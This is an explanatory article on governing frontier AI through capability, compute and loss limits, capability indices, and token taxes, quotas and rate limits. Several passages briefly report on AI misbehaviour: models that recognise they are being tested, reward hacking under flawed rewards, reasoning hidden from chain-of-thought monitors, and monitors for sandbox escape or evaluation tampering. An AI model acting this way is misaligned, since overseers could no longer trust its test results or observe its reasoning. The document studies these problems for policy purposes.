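# Combining capability limits with price and quota controls on frontier AI

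## What are capability limits, and what are price and quota controls?

A capability limit is a rule on how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) model may become. Price and quota controls set who may use an existing model, how much, how fast and at what price. Governments can impose both by law, and laboratories can adopt them voluntarily. Both mainly concern frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines these as highly capable general models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

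Both kinds of control are under discussion in late 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November, calls for limits on how far superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may exceed people, and the rival laboratory Anthropic has offered to work on shared measures. The US government has already restricted access to some finished models. Governments that ration access still have to decide whether to let anyone build stronger models, and laboratories still have to decide who gets the models that a capability limit allows.

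### How developers make and serve a model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) identifies data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute", as the three technical inputs to an AI model. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives a simplified account of how developers combine them. They build a large computer, use it to pretrain a model on a very large body of data, and then apply other techniques to draw out abilities that pretraining left latent.

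Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers then usually apply reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for good results on set tasks. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Developers cannot reliably predict what this training will produce. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which level of predictive skill, and this matters for any rule that tries to forbid an ability in advance.

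Inference is running a trained model to get answers. Every answer takes computation, so sellers count input and output tokens and either bill for them or sell subscriptions with limited use. Many copies of a model can run at once, so a single training run can serve millions of people.

Customers use a hosted model through a chatbot or an API (a connection through which one program calls another), while the model runs on machines controlled by the developer or a cloud company. The developer can therefore check who a customer is, count the tokens they use, raise the price or close the account. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run the model without the developer's consent. The developer can't control the use of downloaded copies in these ways or recall them. Rules on price and quantity therefore require a hosted model, whereas rules on what developers may build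 or release can cover both kinds.

Some abilities of hosted models can spread to open-weight models. A rival can copy them by training its own model on a hosted model's outputs, a technique called distillation, and then publish the result. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* uses the broader term "drafting" instead, after cyclists who ride in another's slipstream. Laboratories that trail the leaders also benefit from efficiency gains that others have proven, published techniques and stolen secrets, and a limit on customers' use would not close those three channels.

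### Four points at which a rule can take hold

If a laboratory plans a new model, Model M, a rule could change the outcome at four points between the first experiments and the first sale.

Research computation is used before Model M exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work behind a frontier model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which needs its own chips because staff have to test ideas. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an illustrative laboratory that spends 64% of its compute on research to raise capabilities, 19% on serving customers, and the rest on safeguards, other research and idle time. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would verify such figures and a cap would limit the capabilities share. In its second illustration, that share falls to 19% and the customers' share rises to 51%.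 This type of rule slows the arrival of all later models rather than targeting a particular one.

The laboratory then commits chips to the training run. A compute cap at this stage would forbid any run above a stated number of arithmetic operations. Sastry and colleagues explain why regulators find such a cap attractive. A big run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of power. Computation is also easy to count, and a few firms dominate key steps in making the chips. Authorities can keep physical chips out of someone's hands, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy.

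But operations are only a proxy for ability, and in 2026 they were a rather poor one. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. McCandlish credited better algorithms with much of the recent progress. A true capability cap would require testing Model M itself, and by then the laboratory may already have built a model that the cap forbids.

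Rules at this point can also cover timing. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 until January at the earliest so its security work could advance first, as Global News reported in *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*.

Once training ends, the company can use Model M internally before releasing it to customers. Such use is already substantial. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), from August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development and took some part in more than 90% of it, by the company's own index. Customer prices and quotas don't restrict this use, because the company supplies itself, so limiting it requires a rule on internal use. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that companies do AI research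 only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine. Global News reported that Anthropic has set itself a 14-day wait, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days.

Sale to outsiders is the last of the four points and the only one where access controls on customers apply. The laboratory or a regulator can delay the release of Model M, restrict the model to approved customers, ration it or raise its price. ChinaTalk distinguishes limits on a laboratory's inputs from delays in releasing its finished models, and counts only the input limits as slowing AI, because capabilities inside the laboratory keep growing during a release delay.

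The four points draw on the same chips and the same money. Sales of Model M help pay for research on its successor, so a tax that cuts sales may slow that research. But a drop in sales also frees up chips, which the laboratory can use for research unless another rule prevents it. We cannot tell from reasoning alone which effect is larger.

### Controls that are easy to confuse

An access control is any rule on who may use a model, how much, how fast or at what price. The table lists the main access controls alongside the caps and the minimum allocation. Its examples and figures are invented.

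| Control | Meaning | Example for Model M |
|---|---|---|
| Capability cap | Nobody may build, use or release a model above a stated level of ability | No release if the model passes a set test of breaking into networks |
| Compute cap | A limit on computation for training or research | No training run above 10²⁶ operations |
| Vetting | A check on who a customer is and what the use is for | Only approved hospitals and universities may open an account |
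| Quota | A limit on the amount of use, per user, per country or in total | 50 million tokens a year for each customer |
| Rate limit | A limit on use per minute, hour or day | One million tokens a day |
| Minimum allocation | At least a stated share of compute must serve a given purpose | Half of all compute must serve outside customers |
| Price floor | The lowest price a seller may charge | At least $20 per million tokens |
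| Price ceiling | The highest price a seller may charge | At most $5 per million tokens |
| Token tax | A charge on each token sold to a user | $2 per million tokens |
| Capability-gated tax | A tax on use whose rate rises with the model's capability | $1 for a weak model, $10 for Model M |

A price floor or a tax makes each token more expensive, so customers use fewer. The seller keeps the extra money under a floor, while the government collects it under a tax. A price ceiling is instead meant to make the model affordable to more people, but it may fail if the seller then finds some customers not worth serving.

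Quantity rules can also either restrain use, by setting a maximum (a quota), or secure it, by setting a minimum allocation. Lifland and colleagues propose, as one option, that at least 70% of a company's compute go to inference for outside customers and at least 25% to safety research with published code and results. Those minimums leave at most 5% for everything else, so a rule that guarantees supply to customers also severely caps research. At 100% for customers, the rule becomes a pause on development, which is the simplest option on their list. A high customer minimum is also hard to combine with a heavy token tax, because the company would have to use most of its machines to serve customers while the tax drove customers away.

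Vetting determines who may use Model M, and a quota limits how much each customer can use it. Without a quota, a customer who passes vetting under false pretences can use the model as much as they like. A quota alone still lets everyone use the model a little, which may be enough for some harms. Rate limits restrict speed more than volume, so a customer limited to a million tokens a day can still collect 365 million in a year.

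The capability-gated tax combines features of both kinds of control. Like a cap, it depends on how capable a model is, but it makes stronger models more expensive instead of banning them. It also avoids a problem with caps that stay in place for years. As chips and algorithms improve, a gap called overhang grows between what the cap allows and what developers could build without it. The larger the overhang, the more sudden the jump in capability when the regulator lifts the cap.

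### Some terms from economics

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a transaction. If a customer pays $20 for access to a model and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the cost falls on others, and the price gives the buyer and seller no reason to consider it. Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they do pay. A person who values a subscription at $50 a month and gets it for $20 has a surplus of $30 a month. Market power is a seller's ability to keep its price above the competitive level without losing too many customers to rivals.

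Two controls are complements if tightening one makes it more worthwhile to tighten the other, and substitutes if it makes it less worthwhile. In a house with two doors, the locks on the front and back are complements, because a burglar can walk in through whichever door is unlocked. Two locks on the same door are substitutes, because the second adds little once the first is strong. If an equally capable open-weight model is free to download, strict vetting for a hosted model is like locking only one of two doors. The same two controls can be complements against one harm and substitutes against another.

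### Three kinds of harm

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) lists risks of AI including loss of control over AI systems, their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. These risks arise in different ways, so a control that prevents one may not prevent another.

Misuse by customers occurs when a person who wants to do harm gets help from a model. Anderljung and colleagues give the example of a non-expert who designs and makes a new biological or chemical weapon. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the amount of misuse depends on what safeguards a developer puts in place and how it tests them. Access controls address this harm directly, at least for hosted models, because they determine who can query the model and how often. A capability cap also addresses it by limiting how much help the model can give anyone.

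Other harm can occur without a customer. A model could escape its developer's control while it is still being used inside the company, or a thief could copy its parameters before release. OpenAI's *introducing ai futures* draws a slightly different line, between harm by malicious people and risks that do not originate with them. Theft involves a malicious person, but a token tax or customer quota would not stop the thief, who is not a customer. The rules that can directly address this kind of harm apply to research, training, internal use and the company's own security.

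AI can disrupt work without any crime or accident, when customers use a permitted model for so many ordinary tasks that employers need fewer people for some jobs. Vetting customers would do little to prevent this, because they are firms that would pass any check. The disruption depends on how capable the model is, how much firms use it and what it costs compared with a wage. A token tax could slow the change, but it would also raise the price for a clinic that cannot find staff.

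## How can a limit on capability be measured and enforced?

Under a capability cap, developers need a measure to know when to stop. A good measure would be available before the model exists, outsiders could check it, and it would change whenever the model became more capable. No measure now in use meets all three conditions.

### Counting operations

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of training text, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. A developer can calculate this before the run starts, and a regulator can check it roughly against the size of the computing cluster. Caputo (2025) adds that scaling laws, the observed relation between the size of a pretraining run and its results, let regulators roughly predict what a run will produce.

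The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, while California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10²⁶. The European authorities can also designate a model below their threshold because of its capabilities, according to the think tank Third Way. A developer that crosses any of these thresholds takes on safety duties but may still train and sell the model, so none of them is a cap. A compute cap would still require the same count of operations, and experts disagree about what that count should include.

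*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends counting only the large pretraining run, because this fits the scaling laws and regulators would not have to measure again after every later adjustment. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) objects that developers could game such a narrow count, and recommends also counting discarded branches of training, repeated computations and any "teacher" model used for distillation. Suppose a laboratory uses 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a teacher that it never sells and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller model on the teacher's outputs. The smaller model's total would be half the EU threshold of 10²⁵ under the narrow count and three and a half times the threshold under the wide one.

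Better algorithms are a bigger problem for a compute threshold than accounting is. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in both American state laws. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶, provided nothing limits its internal research. Since June, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers. That would cover more of today's models, but better algorithms would make it less effective over time too.

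A limit on total research computation deals with part of this problem, because the experiments that lead to better algorithms also use chips. It applies to a company rather than a model, as Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend for frontier AI law in general in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. The company can track its total while research is under way, but it is harder to verify which research counts as safety work. Infobae reported that Anthropic calculated that 6% of its research and development compute went to safety work in one week of July 2026, so laboratories can produce such numbers. But the company decided what counted as safety, and an experiment on how models learn could plausibly be classified either way. Auditors would need to see what each job was for. Even if the count were honest, the limit would not cap capability, because a laboratory could eventually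 reach any level while staying within its annual allowance.

### Pachocki's proposal: a limit on loss

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI published the company's pretraining loss from GPT-3.5 onward and proposed that laboratories use it to set common limits. Loss measures how well a model predicts text. The tester takes text that the model did not train on and records the probability *p* that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average over all *N* tokens:

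L = −(1/N) × Σ ln *p*(token | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is e^L, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Pachocki gives log-perplexity, which is L itself, and lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics scored about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, these scores correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

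Pachocki favors loss as the measure because new abilities are hard to foresee. Benchmarks measure only the abilities that somebody thought to test, whereas loss has kept falling as new ones appeared. GPT-4, with a loss of about 0.91, could make productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Large advances in cybersecurity and mathematics came below 0.8. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 without knowing what they will be, and OpenAI already had an unreleased model at 0.732 in November. A developer can also measure loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a limit on loss could take effect earlier than one based on the finished model.

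Under the proposal, developers would commit to an initial limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to a concrete condition for exceeding it. For example, Pachocki suggests that they could exceed it once there is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The timing reflects a concern that AI may soon improve pretraining. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of such discoveries is conceivable as early as 2027, and that work on alignment and monitoring would probably not keep up.

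Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, built on the idea eight days later. They want progress past each successive threshold to require proof of sufficient safeguards, starting with a condition on monitorability, meaning how well people can observe what a model is doing. They would also limit how far AI may exceed people, even if it were perfectly aligned, because something far beyond human understanding may also be beyond human control. This concern differs from Pachocki's, and better monitoring alone might not resolve it. Altman and Brockman call perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ, though they would use it alongside other evaluations.

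Pachocki concedes that perplexity has several weaknesses as a measure of capability. It corresponds to no task that anyone cares about. Chain-of-thought reasoning raises capability drastically but does not lower perplexity. Text also contains some randomness that no model can predict, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. Near that floor, smaller falls in loss would correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A regulator who spaced successive limits evenly would then permit larger and larger jumps in intelligence.

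Comparing companies' models is also difficult because companies use different test sets and divide text into tokens differently. A model with longer tokens has more to predict at each step, so its loss per token can be higher even if it is just as good. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, reports one valid comparison, in which Microsoft, with OpenAI's permission, ran its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's test set, divided into tokens the same way, and scored 0.819. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft suggested that laboratories instead report bits per byte, which measures loss relative to the length of the text rather than the number of tokens. Laboratories would still need a shared test set, and OpenAI could hardly publish its internal code to serve as one.

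### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for the Claude Sonnet models of 2024 and early 2025. By November 2026 it had reached 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model, and 0.225 for an unreleased one. These values can't be used to judge which company is ahead, because each company uses its own data and units.

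Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit. The main evidence is a comparison with Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. 机器之心 reported these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
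| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models, yet it scores 12 points below o3. A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

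Large-scale reinforcement learning accounts for much of the difference. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. More recently, the reverse has happened. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's loss had been falling roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the index. These observations cover only a few model families, but they are enough to show that a given fall in loss does not always bring the same gain in ability. They do not refute Pachocki's claim that big falls in loss can bring unexpected abilities. Mowshowitz doubts that claim because everything else about the models was improving at the same time.

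Kaplan also expects developers to distort the measure, because a cap would make them want their models to look weak, whereas they usually want high benchmark scores. They could raise the measured loss by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, by training partly on a different objective, or by letting the format of the test data drift from what the model was trained on. The model could still be just as capable after reinforcement learning. Developers would lose almost nothing by making pretraining loss worse, since customers do not buy it.

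Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining could make models less safe. Laboratories would have a reason to use smaller base models and more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to chase high scores when the reward is flawed. Anthropic runs thousands of training environments, so some are likely to have flawed rewards. In its automated audits, models with stronger pretraining had lower scores for misaligned behaviour: 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have lowered its score.

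OpenAI has the opposite concern, that stronger pretraining lets a model do more reasoning without writing it down. Kaplan accepts that this happens but replies, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, that developers can strengthen the separate models that monitor for specific misconduct, such as escaping a sandbox or tampering with an evaluation. Neither company has shown which danger is greater. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that a limit on loss would also give laboratories time to find better training methods, so an overhang would build up.

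Instead of a single limit, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. OpenAI had also asked for measurements besides loss. The two companies disagree mainly about how heavily to rely on loss.

### Testing the finished model

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses item response theory, a statistical method also used to score exams. hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes how the index places models and benchmarks on one scale even when not every model has been run on every benchmark. In a standard version, the chance that a model of ability θ succeeds on a task of difficulty *b* is 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))), where *a* sets how sharply the task separates weak models from strong ones. Unlike loss and operation counts, the score reflects gains from reinforcement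 learning and better algorithms. However, the developer gets the score only after the model has been trained.

An index also needs tasks hard enough to distinguish between the strongest models. On MMLU, a widely used set of exam-style questions, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so legitimate scores can't go much above 93%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. MMLU can't distinguish between models beyond that level. A regulator would have to keep adding harder tests, and each addition could shift the scale used to set the legal limit.

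The choice of tests affects a model's score even when the tests are hard. Anthropic's version of the index uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so outsiders cannot reproduce it, and its scores are not comparable with those on the public index. The research group Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.06 on the public index, with a 90% interval from 145.34 to 148.51, while Anthropic puts it at 149 on its own. A cap of 148 would therefore allow o3 under Epoch AI's estimate but prohibit it under Anthropic's.

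Kaplan argues that an index is harder to game than loss, because a developer who wants a low score must either sell a worse product or lie to auditors. But sshh shows in *Understanding AI Benchmarks* that a score also depends on the model's settings, the software and tools used with it, and the grading method. A developer could therefore get a low score more easily by testing a model with poor tools and little reasoning time, reporting the result truthfully, and then selling the model with better tools. A cap would have to specify the test conditions and require developers to sell the model in the same configuration.

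Tests for dangerous abilities come closest to measuring the harm a cap is meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a simulation in which novices attempt the core steps of a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures how much the model helps. Developers decide in advance which abilities would be intolerable without enough safeguards, so these tests cannot cover the unforeseen abilities that worry Pachocki.

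A low score may also be the fault of the test. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with and without optimised tools and prompts, since the same model performs better with optimised ones. An evaluator may have only days to do that optimisation, while a customer has months. Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase as loss falls, so tests for dangerous abilities may become less reliable for the models that most need testing.

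### Who could check

Nearly all the loss figures in the November and December exchange came from companies measuring their own models. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the same problem with Anthropic's delay to its next pretraining run, since nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from its 14-day wait. The article acknowledges that Anthropic had disclosed a delay in its stock market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

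Kaplan proposes embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's who can test unreleased models. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to them. Any cap on building or internal use requires such access. In November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, against 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A regulator who examined only products on sale would have missed the stronger model.

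When evaluators discover a breach, somebody has to act on it. Under the OpenAI proposals, the laboratories themselves would commit to stopping. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, even though this put it at a real competitive disadvantage and it didn't know whether its rivals followed comparable standards. A law could instead penalize laboratories that don't stop. It could also require a different check at each stage: a compute threshold that triggers inspection before a run, a loss measurement before reinforcement learning, and tests before internal use. A model that stayed within one limit might then exceed another. But if compute alone triggered inspection, a run that needed little of it because of an unusually good algorithm could still escape inspection altogether.

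### The same model with more tokens

Even an accurate test of a finished model leaves out how much computation the model spends on a problem, which the user controls. Reasoning models produce extra tokens to work through a task before answering. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown criticises the usual benchmark tables because they ignore how long a model may reason. The public Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Part of that gain comes from training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of extra tokens.

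An experiment described by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, comes closer because it tested the same models at different settings. An AI agent had to estimate the thermal properties of a material sample and predict a measurement it was not allowed to make. It had a simulator, but the simulator could be wrong, for example because it left out heat escaping through the sides of the sample. When the simulator omitted real physics like this, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were reliable at their default settings. The Claude 5.5 models recovered only at their highest reasoning setting, which allows more tokens for reasoning. Older models and open-weight models failed altogether.

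The Claude 5.5 models had the same parameters and pretraining loss at both settings. An evaluator who used the default would have concluded that they could not do the task, even though they could when a customer paid for more reasoning. The older models' failure suggests that extra tokens make up for a weaker model only within some range. The reasoning setting is a coarse control, so the experiment does not establish how much ability a given number of extra tokens adds.

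Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* were 2%, for example, ten attempts would give an 18% chance and a hundred would give 87%. Repetition helps most when the user can recognise a success, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the gain may be smaller.

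A usage quota is partly a limit on capability. If a task takes Model M five million tokens and a customer may buy only two million, the customer can't use Model M to do the task. A quota can also make a capability cap more accurate, because a regulator could test Model M at a stated token budget and then hold customers to that budget. A rate limit may only delay the customer, and several accounts could pool their allowances under either kind of limit.

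A token quota, like a compute cap, becomes less restrictive as models improve. The task that took Model M five million tokens is out of reach for the customer with a two-million-token quota, but if next year's model needs only half a million tokens, that customer can do it four times.

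## How do price, rate and quota controls on use work?

Companies that sell access to AI models already price, meter and limit each customer's use. They do this to cover their costs and share out scarce computing capacity, but a government could build on the same systems to control use.

### What providers already charge and limit

Customers who use a model through an API usually pay per token. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's strongest public model at $8 per million input tokens (the text a customer sends) and $40 per million output tokens (the text the model generates). *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that output costs more because a model reads a prompt in a single pass but writes its answer step by step. Customers also pay for reasoning tokens, which make up the model's intermediate steps.

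Providers also limit how fast customers can use their models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) recorded the limits that large providers published in May 2026. Anthropic's ranged from 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute on the lowest tier to 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute on the highest. A customer sending text around the clock could send 43 million tokens a day on the lowest tier and up to 14.4 billion on the highest. OpenAI moved customers up through five paid tiers as their payments passed $5, $50, $100, $250 and $1,000, regardless of what they used the model for. Anthropic has since renamed its tiers Start, Build and Scale, according to *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, and still sets each limit for an organisation as a whole.

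According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, a customer's allowance refills continuously instead of resetting at fixed times. A limit of 60 requests a minute may be enforced as one request a second, in which case a customer who sends all 60 at once gets errors. Anthropic says it sets limits to prevent accidental overspending and to share resources fairly. It also caps how much customers in each tier can spend, and customers can set a lower cap for themselves.

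Ansari classifies 20 ways to govern a model while people are using it, including cryptographic proof of which model produced an answer. Ansari rates 15 of them as "currently deployable", among them token counting, tiered access and rate limits. The rating means only that a major provider already runs the underlying technology commercially. Ansari assesses resistance to evasion separately, and finds rate limits adequate against users with few resources but only partly effective against better-resourced ones, including states. These ratings are one researcher's judgements, based on documents rather than tests. A second rater scored the readiness of seven mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five.

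### How sellers sort customers

A seller would like to charge more to customers who value the model more, but it can't see how much each one values it. It can instead offer several combinations of price and service and learn about customers from their choices, which economists call screening.

Sellers can screen customers by offering different speeds. Anthropic charges double for a fast mode of Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly, and *Claude Model Pricing* lists half-price batch processing for work that can wait. McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026), in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens*, model customers who differ in urgency, number of tasks and willingness to pay. If the seller offers faster and slower hardware, customers sort themselves by urgency, and pricing within each speed becomes much simpler. In their model, with costs based on clusters of eight Nvidia chips, offering two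 speeds earned 26–66% more profit than offering the best single speed.

Sellers can also use token caps to separate users by urgency. Zhong (2025), in *Token Is All You Price*, considers a user who values the answer to a question at e^(−rt) if it arrives at time *t*, where *r* is the user's urgency and is unknown to the seller. Zhong proves that the seller earns the most by offering a single model, the one that users would choose for themselves, with a menu of token caps at different prices, even though it could design a different model for every level of urgency. When a user reaches the cap, the model stops producing useful output. Patient users buy larger caps than urgent users because a late answer is worth more to them.

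In Zhong's worked example, urgency is spread evenly between 1 and 2. The most urgent user gets a cap of 0.125 units at a price of 0.184. At an urgency of 1.5, the cap doubles and the price rises by about 12%. At 1.25, the cap doubles again and the price rises by a further 3%. Additional tokens cost less because the user has probably found the answer before needing them.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models*, also arrive at a menu of token budgets, but their users differ in how much they value many separate tasks. More tokens improve each answer, with diminishing returns. In the paper's first version, *The Economics of Large Language Models* (2025), a single number θ summarises a user's demand under a standard production function. For a user who has a share *s* of all possible tasks and values each at *w*:

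θ = w × s^(1−α−β)

α and β measure how strongly input and output tokens improve an answer. If α + β = 0.5, a lawyer who values a quarter of the tasks at 10 and a student who values all of them at 5 both have θ = 5. They want the same total number of tokens, so the seller can offer them the same budget without knowing how they will use it. Under the most profitable contract in the revised paper, the customer commits to a budget and then spends it on different kinds of token, each priced at cost.

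Real subscriptions look similar. In *How should AI be priced?* (Toulouse School of Economics, 2026), Smolin notes that Anthropic's plans, which ranged from $20 to $200 a month, offered the same family of models with different amounts of computation. OpenAI's $200 plan also unlocked stronger reasoning. API customers, by contrast, pay a flat price per token. Smolin takes this as a sign that companies are putting growth ahead of short-term profit, whereas McDougall and Sankaralingam find that a price that doesn't vary with volume can be the most profitable.

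Zhong and Bergemann and colleagues both start from a single seller that maximises revenue, and neither includes harm to third parties, so their results don't address misuse. Zhong also assumes that tokens cost nothing to produce and that the model finds the right answer if it runs for long enough. Adding a constant cost per token would not change the form of the menu, but if users also accept imperfect answers, the best menu lets quality decline as they approach the cap. Bergemann and colleagues extend their model to competition from open-source models, but still study only what sellers earn and what customers want. These menus sort people by what they will pay, so a patient, well-funded attacker would buy the largest plan. A regulator who wants to sort people by intention needs vetting as well.

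### What public controls do to price and use

An example with invented numbers shows how the public versions differ. At a price of *P* dollars per million tokens, customers want (200 − 10*P*) billion tokens of Model M a day, and sellers offer 10*P* billion. Without controls, the price settles at $10 and daily use at 100 billion tokens.

Near that point, a 1% rise in price cuts demand by about 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated a slightly stronger response, using day-to-day price differences between companies that serve the same model. Those customers could switch companies, but they could not avoid a tax on every seller that way, so total use might respond less in the short run.

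| Control | Buyers pay | Sellers keep | Daily use | Who gains or loses the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $10 | 100 billion | No difference |
| Token tax of $2 | $11 | $9 | 90 billion | Government collects $2 |
| Capability-gated tax, $10 for Model M | $15 | $5 | 50 billion | Government collects $10 |
| Price floor of $15 | $15 | $15 | 50 billion | Sellers keep the increase |
| Price ceiling of $5 | $5 plus waiting | $5 | 50 billion | Buyers lose time, or resellers gain |
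| Quota of 1 billion a day per customer | $7.33 | $7.33 | 73 billion | Small customers pay less |
| Total quota of 50 billion, with auctioned permits | $15 | $5 | 50 billion | Government collects $10 |

**Token tax.** The $2 tax raises the buyers' price by only $1, because sellers in this example accept a lower price when demand falls. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a percentage tax instead. At a rate of 10%, a seller that bills $1 owes the government 10 cents. The tax is meant to replace public revenue if AI displaces taxed labour, not to prevent misuse. They would collect it in the customer's country, so that a company could not avoid it by moving its machines abroad. They would also exempt businesses' intermediate use, such as a chatbot that one company sells to another. This would protect investment, but the tax would then do little to limit firms' use of AI.

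A tax authority also has to know how many tokens a company sold. Sellers could underreport by splitting the same text into fewer tokens, leaving out hidden reasoning tokens or misstating which model they used. Irwin and colleagues would first have cloud companies check token counts against their own logs. If that failed, the authority would charge an average amount for that type of model. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model generates its output. The first two methods are still unsolved research problems, so for now the tax would depend on these intrusive inspections.

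The main alternative to a token tax is a tax on computation. Irwin and colleagues accept that this may be easier to audit, but object that it would be a less stable measure of the work AI displaces. If better engineering halves the operations a model needs to write the same 1,000-token website, a tax on computation halves too, while they say the token tax stays the same. That holds only for a fixed charge per token. Under their own percentage tax, the payment would also fall if the seller passed on its savings as a lower price. Even a fixed charge would halve if a later model could write the website in 500 tokens. A tax on computation could also reach a company that runs an open-weight model on rented machines and never sells a token. Irwin and colleagues are open to combining the two taxes.

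**Capability-gated tax.** Suppose a weaker model sells for $2 and, as with Model M, the seller passes half of any tax on to buyers. A uniform $2 tax would raise the weaker model's price by 50% and Model M's by 10%, leaving the price gap at $8. A tax of $1 on the weaker model and $10 on Model M would widen the gap to $12.50, giving customers with easy tasks more reason to choose the weaker model. Deciding which rate applies is difficult because two versions of a capability index can put the same model on opposite sides of a threshold, as with o3. If the rate rose gradually with the index score, small differences in score would change the tax less.

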